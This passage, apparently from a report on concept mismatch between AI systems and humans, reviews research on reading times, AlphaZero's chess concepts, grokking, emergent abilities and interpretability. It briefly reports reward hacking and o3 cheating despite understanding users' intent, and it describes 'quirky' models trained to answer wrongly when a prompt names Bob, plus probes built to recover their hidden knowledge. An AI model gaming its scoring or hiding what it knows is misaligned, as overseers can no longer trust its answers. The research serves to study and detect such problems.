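A language model's poor fit to reading times may have little to do with concepts. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, argue that reading speed mostly follows simple statistics, such as how common a word is and how often it follows the word before it. They point out that a reader usually spends less than 250 milliseconds on a word, while the brain signal associated with retrieving its meaning occurs 300 to 500 milliseconds after the word appears. Readers therefore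 often start preparing their next eye movement before they have fully worked out what the preceding text means.

In collections of text with up to trillions of tokens, counts of single words and word pairs predicted people's reading times better than counts of longer sequences did. These simple counts did not become worse predictors when they were based on more text. The Pythia models' word predictions matched reading times best at about the same point in training at which they most resembled the simple counts.

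If Michaelov and Levy are right, the later models moved away from a shallow habit in how people's eyes move when they read. The models could still have come to understand sentences more as people do. The smoothest curve in this research would then provide little evidence about concept mismatch.

The direction of the curve also depends on what people read. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, trained Chinese language models of five sizes on the same 30 billion tokens and saved 40 copies of each. They compared the models with the eye movements of people reading a detective novel, news reports and short encyclopedia-style passages. The table shows how much adding each model's surprisal improved predictions of total reading time, averaged over the later part of training. The three sets of readings differ in size, so the numbers can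 be compared only within a row.

| Text | 14 million parameters | 70 million | 160 million | 410 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

Every increase in size brought the model closer to readers on the novel, so a study using only the novel would have found no drift. On the news reports, the fit peaked at the middle size. On the encyclopedia-style passages, the largest model had lost almost three quarters of the best model's advantage. After the peak, models that more closely resembled simple word counts fit readers better on the news reports and the encyclopedia-style passages, as Michaelov and Levy would predict, but the novel followed this pattern less closely.

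Brain scans give a further reason for caution. Lin and Schuler (2025), in *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, tested the same 17 models that Oh and Schuler had used in 2022 against two sets of scans, one from 78 people listening to stories and the other from smaller groups reading short passages. In both sets, surprisal from larger models predicted brain activity less well, although the trend was less regular than for reading times. In one alternative analysis of the smaller set, the trend was no longer statistically significant.

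The decline therefore isn't specific to eye movements. But Lin and Schuler note that other researchers found the opposite trend when they predicted brain activity from the models' internal activity instead of from their word probabilities. A larger model's next-word predictions may thus be less human-like even though its internal representations are more brain-like. A developer who measured only one could draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

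### Measurements on which larger models come closer to people

Asking people and models to compare things is a more direct way to study concepts. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) did this for 128 objects, such as a lion, a banjo and a car. They gave each of 77 models about 35,000 questions of the form "which of these two things is more similar to a third?" They used each model's answers to build a map in which similar objects lie close together, and compared it with a map based on 4.7 million judgments from more than 12,000 people. Because turning or resizing a map doesn't change its pattern, they lined up the two maps as well as possible, then calculated how much of the human pattern the model's map explained.

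Larger models had more human-like maps. Alignment had a correlation of 0.45 with model size and 0.33 with the amount of training data. But large models also tend to differ from small ones in other ways, and when the researchers considered all the factors together, neither size nor the amount of training data explained anything further. The strongest predictor was instruction tuning, a later stage of training in which a model learns to follow requests. Width, the number of values a model uses to represent each token, also mattered.

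A model's resemblance to people can change during development even when its size stays the same. For a few model families, Studdiford and colleagues compared copies saved after different kinds of later training. Training on example answers and on people's preferences seemed to bring the models' maps closer to the human one, while training on tasks with checkable answers had less effect, but there were too few copies to draw firm conclusions. Most of the study's other evidence is also correlational, because it compared existing models instead of training new ones that differed in only one respect.

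General ability only partly predicted alignment. Across the models, alignment correlated at 0.74 with BIG-Bench Hard, a broad reasoning test, but at only 0.36 with a test of multistep reasoning about stories. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the newest commercial model in any of these comparisons, scored 90.9 on BIG-Bench Hard, but several open models with much lower scores had more human-like maps. FastText, an older and far smaller system that gives each word one fixed set of numbers, also did notably well.

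Models matched people more closely on furniture and containers than on animals and food, and more closely on typical members of a category than on unusual ones. They matched people less closely on words with several meanings. Two concepts can match at the centre of a category but differ at its edge, so a model that classifies a robin as a bird may still be unreliable on borderline cases.

Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) examined different kinds of meaning separately in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*. Twenty Chinese speakers rated 766 words on ten scales, including how strongly each word relates to space, time, movement, causes, emotion and living things. Five language models rated the same words using the same instructions. OpenAI has not published the models' sizes, so the researchers ranked them by estimated size, from GPT-3.5 to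 GPT-4.1.

Higher-ranked models gave ratings whose overall pattern was closer to the human one, but rank explained only about 16% of the variation in closeness. Agreement with people improved significantly with rank on eight of the ten scales, all except emotion and animacy (whether something is alive). The study tested only five models, too few to reliably detect a small improvement, and none of them is among today's strongest.

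The same study recorded the brain activity of a person telling stories and of 22 people who later listened to them. The researchers used the ratings to predict how the listeners' brain activity followed the speaker's, and overall the models' ratings worked about as well as the human ones. On individual scales, however, Hong and colleagues found the largest differences for animacy, emotion and how strongly a word relates to social life. Many human values depend on these kinds of meaning. Judging whether an action harms someone, for example, requires knowing who can be harmed and how they might feel.

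An average can hide such unevenness. Suppose a study tracks ten concepts, and a model starts with an agreement score of 90 on each. The average falls to 85 if all ten scores fall to 85, but also if nine stay at 90 and one falls to 40. A developer who sees only the average can't tell these cases apart, though the second would be much more dangerous if the AI's goal depended on the concept that fell to 40. Even with separate scores for each concept, the developer wouldn't know which ones guide the model's actions, because a model can understand what users want and still cheat, as o3 did.

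### Human chess concepts inside AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, so unlike a language model, it could not pick up concepts from human writing or games. It became stronger than any human player. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) examined whether it had still learned concepts that human players use, and when.

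They defined a concept as a rule that gives every chess position a number. The rule for "has both bishops" gives 1 or 0, and the rule for mobility scores how freely a player's pieces can move. Many of the rules came from Stockfish, a chess program whose designers had written human chess knowledge into it. The researchers added 116 of their own, for patterns such as forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once.

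To look for a concept, the researchers ran up to 100,000 positions from human games through a saved copy of the network and recorded 16,384 numbers from each of its 20 layers. They then trained a probe, a simple model that estimates the concept from those numbers. For a concept such as mobility, the probe calculates *w*·*z* + *b*, where *z* is the list of recorded numbers, *w* is a list of weights and *b* is a constant. A penalty kept most of the weights at or near zero so that the probe could not just memorise the positions. The researchers then scored the probe on new positions, with 1 meaning perfect estimates and 0 meaning no better than always guessing the average.

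They repeated this for every layer and for many saved copies from a training run of one million steps, then charted when each concept became readable and where in the network. They used the same human positions each time, so a change in the score had to come from a change in the network. They also trained probes on the raw board and on random numbers for comparison. If a probe could read a concept just as easily from the raw board, reading it from the network would not show what AlphaZero had learned.

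Many human chess concepts were easier to read from AlphaZero's network than from the board, although the readings were usually incomplete. Many became readable at about the same point early in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing fast. A second training run gave very similar results. However, AlphaZero's preferences among opening moves developed differently from those of top human players over the centuries.

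McGrath and colleagues also examined which human concepts went into AlphaZero's estimate of who was winning. They tried to predict that estimate from the human concepts and tracked how the weight of each concept changed during training. Early on, the most important was material, the total value of each side's remaining pieces. King safety and mobility became important only relatively late. This measurement comes closer than the others to the concepts that influence a system's choices, because AlphaZero uses the estimate to pick moves. But it is still a correlation, so a concept can help predict the estimate even if the network does not use it.

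The same charts can show a concept becoming less readable during training, since its score would rise and then fall. The fall would be hard to interpret, because AlphaZero might have stopped using the concept or started storing it in a form that can't be read with a weighted sum.

Something similar can happen between parts of one finished network. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for directions in AlphaZero's internal activity that separate positions with a concept from positions without it. For simple concepts about which pieces are on the board, the separation held in 99% of test cases in the main part of the network, but fell to 95% at one layer of the part that estimates who is winning. They suggest that the network may no longer need to track a particular piece once it is reducing the whole position to a single number. For Stockfish's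 more complicated concepts, the separation held in only about three quarters of cases throughout.

### Chess concepts that grandmasters had to learn

A probe can find only concepts that researchers already have in mind. If AlphaZero developed other concepts late in training, the scores for human concepts could stay high while the program relied more and more on the new ones. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that people did not have, and the earlier example of grandmasters learning from a machine comes from their study.

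The researchers found signs that such concepts existed. They fed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network, then counted the independent patterns of activity each set produced. The raw positions were about equally varied, but in the last layer of the network's main part, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 independent patterns and the human games 7,857, a difference of about 5%. The count is only a rough measure of the number of concepts, but it suggests that most of AlphaZero's patterns also arise in human play.

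To find individual concepts, the researchers started with positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, since these were likely to involve knowledge gained late in training. AlphaZero searches through many possible continuations before choosing a move. For each position, the researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones from the same search. They then looked for the simplest direction in its internal activity that was consistently stronger along the preferred continuation than along the worse ones, and treated that direction as a possible concept behind AlphaZero's plan.

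Many of these directions were useless because they applied to only one position or stood for something people already knew. The researchers therefore tested whether each one could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed concepts that they could describe at least as well with patterns from human games as with patterns from AlphaZero's games, which eliminated 27.1% of those left. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the teaching test and about 17 passed both.

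In the final test, four of the world's top grandmasters tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in such positions, and then tried again. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often after studying than before. In one position, most strong players would continue an attack on one side of the board by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moved its queen back to regroup its pieces on the other side.

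The grandmasters' comments suggested that they understood and appreciated such plans. The new concepts often combined familiar ideas in ways that went against the usual principles of human chess. Schut and colleagues suspect that people learn early which ideas belong in which positions, while AlphaZero had no such habits to overcome.

Human experts could learn even concepts from the last stages of AlphaZero's training, which gives some hope that people can keep up with a machine's concepts as they develop. But the grandmasters saw only concepts that had already passed a teachability test. Their success is little evidence about the directions that the researchers discarded, some of which might have been of the messy kind that Christiano and colleagues fear. Chess also has an unusual advantage, because strong programs can check whether a surprising move is good.

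AlphaZero's goal stayed the same however far its concepts moved from ours, because the rules of chess define a win and the program never had to learn what winning meant. An AI that has to learn what people mean by "harm" or "consent" has no such fixed definition, so a gradual change in its concepts could also change what it tries to achieve.

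## Whether new concepts form abruptly during training

AlphaZero acquired many human chess concepts in an early burst, and most of the Pythia language models' drift away from human readers happened within about 5% of their training. These changes could have been continuous but fast, or truly abrupt. If a network can change how it represents a task in a single jump, developers won't see the change begin gradually, so they need some other sign that it is coming. Researchers have studied this question most closely in very small networks that learn arithmetic.

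### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks to fill in tables of modular arithmetic, in which numbers start again from zero after a fixed limit, as the hours do on a clock. In one experiment, they trained a network on half the entries of a division table for the numbers 0 to 96 and tested it on the other half. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol that gave no information about its size or its neighbours.

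Before step 1,000 of training, the network was almost perfect on the entries it had seen. On the others it did little better than chance until about step 100,000, and it came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. The researchers called this late leap "grokking".

The delay depended on how much data the network had. On another task, when the training set was already near the smallest workable size, removing a further 1% of the data lengthened the typical delay by 40–50%. With plenty of data, accuracy on seen and unseen entries rose roughly together.

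### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what one such network had learned. The network added two numbers from 0 to 112 and gave the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 20 gave 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

A person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more. The network turned the numbers into rotations. On a dial with 113 evenly spaced marks, a pointer that moves 100 marks and then 20 more passes its starting point and stops at mark 7. The network represented each number *a* by the sine and cosine of an angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number that sets how many marks the pointer moves per unit. It then combined the two numbers using a rule from trigonometry:

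cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

It used the matching rule for sines as well. Finally, it gave each possible answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

With only one dial, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. If *k* is 14, an answer wrong by eight scores 0.998, because eight moves of 14 marks come to 112, nearly a full turn. The network used five dials, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer wrong by eight scores only about 1.4. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies from the network's output, its performance fell to chance. When they removed all the others, its performance improved slightly.

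The network and a person using the school method give the same answers, but no step in the network's calculation corresponds to subtracting 113. This is a real example of two ontologies that differ but agree on every case. It is also mildly encouraging about translation, since the researchers could describe the network's method in mathematics that people already knew. But this took them a great deal of manual work, even for a network with one layer and one task.

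### What rose before the leap

Nanda and colleagues then looked at when the rotation method had formed during training. They used two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly as a mechanism develops. The first was the network's error when they kept only the five key frequencies, which shows how well the rotation method works by itself. The second was its error on the training pairs when they removed those frequencies, which shows how much it still relies on memorised answers.

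| Passes through the training data | Inside the network | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training pairs | Low |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The rotation method forms and gradually takes over | Low |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers fade away | Leaps to nearly 100% |

The memorised answers faded because of weight decay, a standard training penalty that pushes a network's weights towards zero. The rotation method needs smaller weights than a long list of memorised answers, so the penalty favours it. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks never switched from memorised answers to the rotation method.

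The network's visible change was therefore sudden even though its internal change was gradual, much like the AI whose score for option B rose smoothly until it switched from A to B. In the middle phase, the network changed how it produced its answers to the training pairs but kept getting them right, so anyone who tested it only on those pairs would have noticed nothing for 8,000 passes. This network's new method was better on unseen pairs, but a network could presumably also change to a worse method without getting any training pairs wrong.

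Some theorists regard grokking as a true jump. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes a mathematical model by Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel in which memorising and generalising are competing stable states. As training continues, generalising becomes the more stable state, and the quantity that describes the network's overall state changes discontinuously. So whether grokking counts as a jump depends partly on which quantity one tracks.

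Nanda and colleagues found the five frequencies by studying the finished network, so the progress measures would not have helped anyone watching it train for the first time. The researchers write that they had no general way to predict when the leap would come. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) later identified the overall size of a network's weights as one cause of the delay before the leap and measured its effect.

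### Jumps created by the scoring rule

Abilities also seemed to appear suddenly as models got larger. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They said nobody could predict such an ability by extending the trend from smaller models.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) traced many of these jumps to the all-or-nothing scoring described earlier. If a model gets each token right independently with probability *p*, its chance of getting a ten-token answer entirely right is *p*¹⁰.

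| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

Small tests exaggerate these jumps. The model in the first row gets about one answer in 1,000 right, so on a test of 100 questions it would score zero about nine times out of ten and appear to lack the ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on four models of the GPT-3 family, which had seemed to acquire arithmetic suddenly. When they counted wrong tokens instead of perfect answers, the improvement was smooth. When they asked many more questions, they found that even the smallest model did better than chance. They also reviewed the abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests. More than 92% of these appeared under one of two scoring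 rules, neither of which gave credit for a near miss.

The same precaution applies to tests for concept mismatch. A test that records only whether an AI classifies an action as harmful may show a sudden reversal. If developers also record the probability the AI gives to "harmful", they may see it fall from 90% to 60% before it drops below 50% and the classification changes.

### Jumps that remain under smooth scoring

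Some jumps remain even when models are graded with smoother scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested saved copies of language models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. Besides accuracy, it tracked two smoother measures, the probability each model gave to the correct choice and a score based on the squared error of its probabilities. All three measures began to improve once the model's general error at predicting text fell below a certain level.

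Averages over many training runs can also make a jump look smooth. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, notes that runs differing only in their random starting point can split into two groups, one with an ability and one without it. Suppose 20% of runs acquire an ability at one model size, 50% at the next and 80% at the one after. The average rises steadily, but a company that trains one model of each size will see the ability appear all at once.

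In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) review the reported jumps and conclude that the scoring method explains some but not all of them. Researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous scores, in the error on single examples and in networks' internal activity. It is still unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect a reorganisation inside the network.

Sudden changes can make a model's behavior worse. Nanda and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which making a model as little as 30% larger led to reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how developers score it.

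### Small jumps beneath a smooth curve

A language model's average error usually falls smoothly during training. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue that this average hides many abrupt changes. If a model learns 1,000 skills suddenly but at different times, and each accounts for a thousandth of the improvement, the average error still appears to fall smoothly.

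To find these hidden changes, they tracked the error on each example separately and split each change in error into parts, according to the direction in which training had moved the network's weights. They then grouped examples whose error had dropped at the same time along the same direction, assuming that these examples depended on the same skill.

They tried this on a model that added three-digit numbers. Grouping the examples by their ordinary error curves showed which digit of the answer the model was learning. The finer method also detected carrying, the step in which a person writes 2 and carries 1 when a column adds up to 12. This model, unlike the one that used rotations, had learned something like the school method.

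Smooth overall progress is weak evidence that each concept changes smoothly. The method can look for sudden changes in single concepts without a list of concepts prepared in advance, but it compares copies of the model saved over a whole training run, and people still have to interpret the groups it finds.

The best-known abrupt change in language models is the formation of induction heads, parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the same word will follow it again. If a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and "Ada" comes up again, an induction head raises the probability of "Lovelace". Barez and colleagues report that Olsson and colleagues (2022) found that these heads formed within a narrow window, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. The models' ability to use earlier parts of a text improved sharply in the same window, while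 the overall error curve had only a small bump.

This jump happens at about the time when the models' word predictions begin to drift away from human reading times. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, found that five sets of Pythia models all acquired the copying ability at about 2.1 billion tokens. Pythia models' predictions matched human reading times best at about the same point. Barez and colleagues cite other work in which the two events occurred together. This timing does not show that one caused the other.

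Even an abrupt change on this scale may consist of gradual ones. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many attention heads slowly developed copying behaviour, and their combined effect produced the sharp improvement.

Concepts can also keep changing slowly after performance levels off. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) tracked how features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to something particular, changed as language models were trained. Some features first responded to a single word fragment and gradually came to respond to a whole grammatical category, such as nouns formed from verbs. This continued after the models' accuracy had levelled off. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) studied a model that links pictures with text. Many of its features already responded to matching pictures and words after 1% of training, but some later came to represent something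 completely different. Developers who identify a concept early in training therefore need to check it again later, even if test scores haven't changed.

### Concept changes after the first stage of training

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to make it a useful assistant. In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) compared a model's concepts before and after each stage of this further training. They used Tulu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters, because its developers released a copy after every stage. Those developers started with the base model Llama 3.1 and trained it first on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then on pairs of answers in which one was better, and finally on tasks with answers that a program could check.

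The researchers recorded the activity in every layer of each copy for 100,000 tokens from Wikipedia. An algorithm grouped tokens that produced similar activity, and each group counted as a concept. To compare two copies, the researchers checked whether both placed the same pairs of tokens equally close together. A score of 1 means the copies organise the tokens identically.

The largest shift came between the base model and supervised fine-tuning. The last two copies were the most alike, with similarity scores of about 0.85 to 0.86 in most layers. No comparison scored below 0.8, so Specht and colleagues suggest that most concepts form in the first stage of training and change only moderately afterwards.

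The changes were concentrated from layer 15 to about layer 22, where the score was lower than at layer 14 in most comparisons. At layer 15, even the best matches between copies sometimes made little sense. One paired a group for the beginnings of names with a group for equality symbols.

The score can stay above 0.8 even if some concepts change a great deal, because it counts two tokens as agreement when neither copy groups them together. In the later layers of the models studied, more than half of the tokens typically belonged to no group. Wikipedia sentences are also a poor place to look for concepts that the later stages of training are meant to shape, such as a request that an assistant should refuse.

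The comparison also leaves open whether the largest shift was abrupt. To find out, researchers would need copies of the model saved during supervised fine-tuning. The comparison doesn't show whether the model moved towards human concepts or away from them either, though Studdiford and colleagues' results on similarity judgments suggest that this kind of training tends to bring models closer to people. In either case, measurements of a base model's concepts may no longer hold for the assistant that developers build from it.

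### Predicting a jump in advance

Barez and colleagues write that nearly all the evidence for early warnings is retrospective. Researchers usually study the finished mechanism, decide what would have shown that it was forming, and then look for that sign in copies of the model saved earlier in training. A few researchers have now predicted jumps before they happened.

One approach uses only the settings of a training run. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted an equation for when induction heads begin to form:

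number of updates = *e*^13.26 / (*B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62)

*B* is the number of passages a model reads before each update of its weights, and *C* is the length of each passage in tokens. A model that reads 16 passages of 1,024 tokens per update should start to form induction heads after about 2,800 updates. Doubling the number of passages reduces the updates needed by about 23%. The predicted and observed starting points had a correlation of 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

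The equation predicts the same timing for every run with the same settings. Howe tried to predict individual runs, using 30 small networks that differed only in their random starting points and learned an artificial language. An induction head relies on another head that keeps track of the previous token, and Howe used the appearance of this earlier head as a warning sign. It typically appeared 975 steps, or about 15% of training, before the copying ability. A rule based on the network's overall error ranked the runs equally well but typically gave only 50 steps' notice.

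Howe then kept the rule unchanged and tested it on new networks. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in all ten runs with a wider network and in nine of ten with a different artificial language. Changing the speed of learning changed the 975-step gap between the alarm and the ability, but the ratio between their times stayed nearly constant. The ability appeared at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm went off. A forecast based on this ratio succeeded in all five runs of a further test.

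Howe also built networks that could never acquire the ability, to test whether the alarm would still go off. It did not go off in the original language, but it did in all ten such networks trained on a language where keeping track of the previous token was useful for other reasons. Howe removed these false alarms by also requiring a slight early improvement in copying.

A more general detector, which needed no information about what the network was supposed to learn, did worse in Howe's experiments on grokking. It seemed at first to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it raised false alarms on new runs and turned out to be responding mostly to changes Howe had made to the training. This is discouraging for concept mismatch, where developers may not know what kind of concept to expect.

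Other forecasts work across models of different sizes. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) gave weaker models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear earlier. The researchers measured how this shift varied with the amount of extra training and used the pattern to predict when more capable models would acquire the ability without it. In some cases, they needed only models trained with a quarter of the computing power required for the ability to appear. Barez and colleagues describe a system that predicts reward hacking from signs such as a reward model's uncertainty. Given one case that led to reward hacking and one that did not, it ranks the first as riskier about 82% of the time.

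In all the successful forecasts, researchers already knew which ability or failure they were looking for. Smooth or early warning signs preceded grokking and induction heads, but researchers learned what to measure only after reverse-engineering networks that had already changed. To forecast a mismatch about harm, developers would have to know which internal change comes before it. They would also need comparable networks in which the mismatch never develops, to measure false alarms. Howe notes that companies training the largest models have only one run of each and no such networks for comparison.

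## Whether tests and interpretability tools can find a hidden mismatch

Developers who cannot predict a mismatch can still look for one in a finished model. They can test how the model uses a concept, or examine its internal activity with interpretability tools, which help them work out what a network represents and how it reaches its answers.

### Models that define a concept correctly and then misapply it

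An exam asks only a few questions about each concept. Teachers assume that a student who can correctly define a haiku can also recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) points out that a few questions are enough because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will make the same mistake in the definition and in every poem.

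The researchers formally define an interpretation of a concept as a rule *f* that marks every possible definition or example as valid or invalid, with *f*\* as the correct rule. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer entirely correctly only if their rule is *f*\*. A language model might pass with a wrong rule that no person would ever have. The researchers call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of the legend.

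Researchers asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The researchers then tested how well the models used the concepts they had defined correctly. The models failed 40% of the time when producing an example, and 40% of the time when editing one so that it did or did not fit the concept. When classifying examples, they were wrong about 28% of the time. The published failure rate for classification is 0.55 because it is scaled so that random guessing scores 1.

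In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then recognised that it did not rhyme. This looks more like several conflicting concepts than one stable concept that differs from ours. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate query which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in only about 2%, but DeepSeek-R1 still failed 39% of the time at producing examples in the main test. A stable but mistaken concept could produce this pattern, and developers would miss such a concept if they only checked whether the model agreed with itself.

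When the exam also required models to classify several examples correctly, those that passed did only modestly better on ten further questions. The researchers argued from examples, without scores from a human comparison group, that people who understood the concepts would not make these mistakes. Newer models may also do much better. Still, the results show that a test that works well for people can miss a model's misunderstanding. The researchers found these errors only because people could judge the answers.

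### The same picture from two different networks

Two models can also give the same output for every possible input while working very differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with tiny networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes the position of a point and gives its colour, so running it on every point shows everything it can do. Testing every input would be impossible for a language model.

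One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where users bred pictures by choosing, from 15 at a time, the parents of the next generation. One line of descent eventually produced a skull. The researchers gave a second network the same layout but random starting weights. They trained it in the usual way to copy the skull point by point, and its skull looks identical to the original.

Each neuron in these networks also produces a picture, so the researchers could see how each network built up the skull. In the Picbreeder network, the left and right sides match from an early layer onwards, and separate neurons handle features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained copy, the sides match only in the final layer, and the earlier layers contain a disorderly patchwork. The researchers also varied one weight at a time. Some weights in the Picbreeder network changed the height of the mouth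 or made the skull wink, while every weight in the copy only distorted the picture.

Kumar and colleagues call the copy's organisation a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network stores one idea, such as symmetry, in disconnected pieces, and entangled because features that should be independent affect one another. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the same problem in terms of cause and effect: two representations can match in everything an observer sees and still differ when someone intervenes on them. Two language models with equal test scores could therefore respond very differently to the same further training.

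It is still a hypothesis that large models have such representations, though Kumar and colleagues offer some suggestive evidence. Asked for the total of three pencils, two pens and four erasers, GPT-3 correctly answered nine in all three trials. Asked about three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered ten every time, as if it had separate methods for counting stationery and animals. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. It may have learned one general method, or it may have learned several and had enough training to cover the gaps between them. Kumar and colleagues note that such clues become harder to find as models improve, whether or not the underlying problem goes away.

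Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, are more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence that led much of the field to believe networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Part of that evidence was a famous neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the last layer of one early image network, people could easily interpret almost none of the neurons. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, they could easily interpret 99–100% of the neurons in that layer. In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will respond.

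Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. If it is correct, the "messy" mismatch that Christiano and colleagues fear most is less likely than it seemed in 2021. But a short description of a neuron could still be wrong about unusual cases, which is where two similar concepts differ.

### Models that give Bob the wrong answer

To test whether a tool can recover what a model has learned, researchers need a model that has learned the right answer but gives a wrong one. They also need to know the right answer themselves. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, created 96 such models by training eight language models separately on 12 sets of questions. They trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. For example, when checking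 sums for Bob, the model had to accept a total only if its first digit was one too high. It would accept 31 + 42 = 73 for Alice and 31 + 42 = 83 for Bob.

The researchers then trained a probe, as others had done with AlphaZero, on the model's internal activity when the prompt mentioned Alice. The probe had to predict whether the model would call a statement true. It could succeed by detecting either whether the statement was true or what the model was about to say. These always match for Alice, just as the direct translator and the human simulator agree on questions that people can check, but they don't always match for Bob.

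A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The researchers compared this with the scores of two other probes, one trained to give Bob's answers and the other trained with correct answers for Alice:

share of the gap recovered = (probe − Bob's answers) / (correct answers − Bob's answers)

In the hardest test, the probe was trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method scored 0.79, compared with 0.53 for Bob's answers and 0.87 for the correct ones, so it recovered about 75% of the gap. It recovered 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training questions. Results on the hard questions varied by subject, from 92% for judging whether a review was positive to 49% for subtraction and 40% for science questions.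 Encouragingly, more capable models gave better results, but the largest had only 12 billion parameters.

Probes of the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while probes of later layers sometimes matched the model's wrong answers to Bob. Both kinds could do well on Alice's questions, so the ambiguity that Christiano and colleagues described in theory also occurs in real networks. To deal with this, the researchers chose the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well as the best one on Alice's questions. This rule does not require correct answers to Bob's questions, but they proposed it after seeing that middle layers worked better. Developers looking for a mismatch that arose naturally could not easily check whether the rule still worked.

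Some probes need almost no correct answers to train on. They look for a pattern that gives opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation. These probes rarely followed Bob's wrong answers, but they recovered only 54% of the gap on hard questions. Training them on questions that people cannot answer would be useful. When the researchers tried something similar by training them on all the questions, one method recovered 15% of the gap and another 36%.

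The researchers also built a detector that learned what the network's activity looked like on Alice's easy questions and flagged activity that looked unusual. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with a score of about 0.95. This resembles the Alignment Research Center's plan to detect when a prediction has an unusual cause. But the sharp switch between two trained ways of answering may have made the detector's task easier, and a natural mismatch might not involve such a switch.

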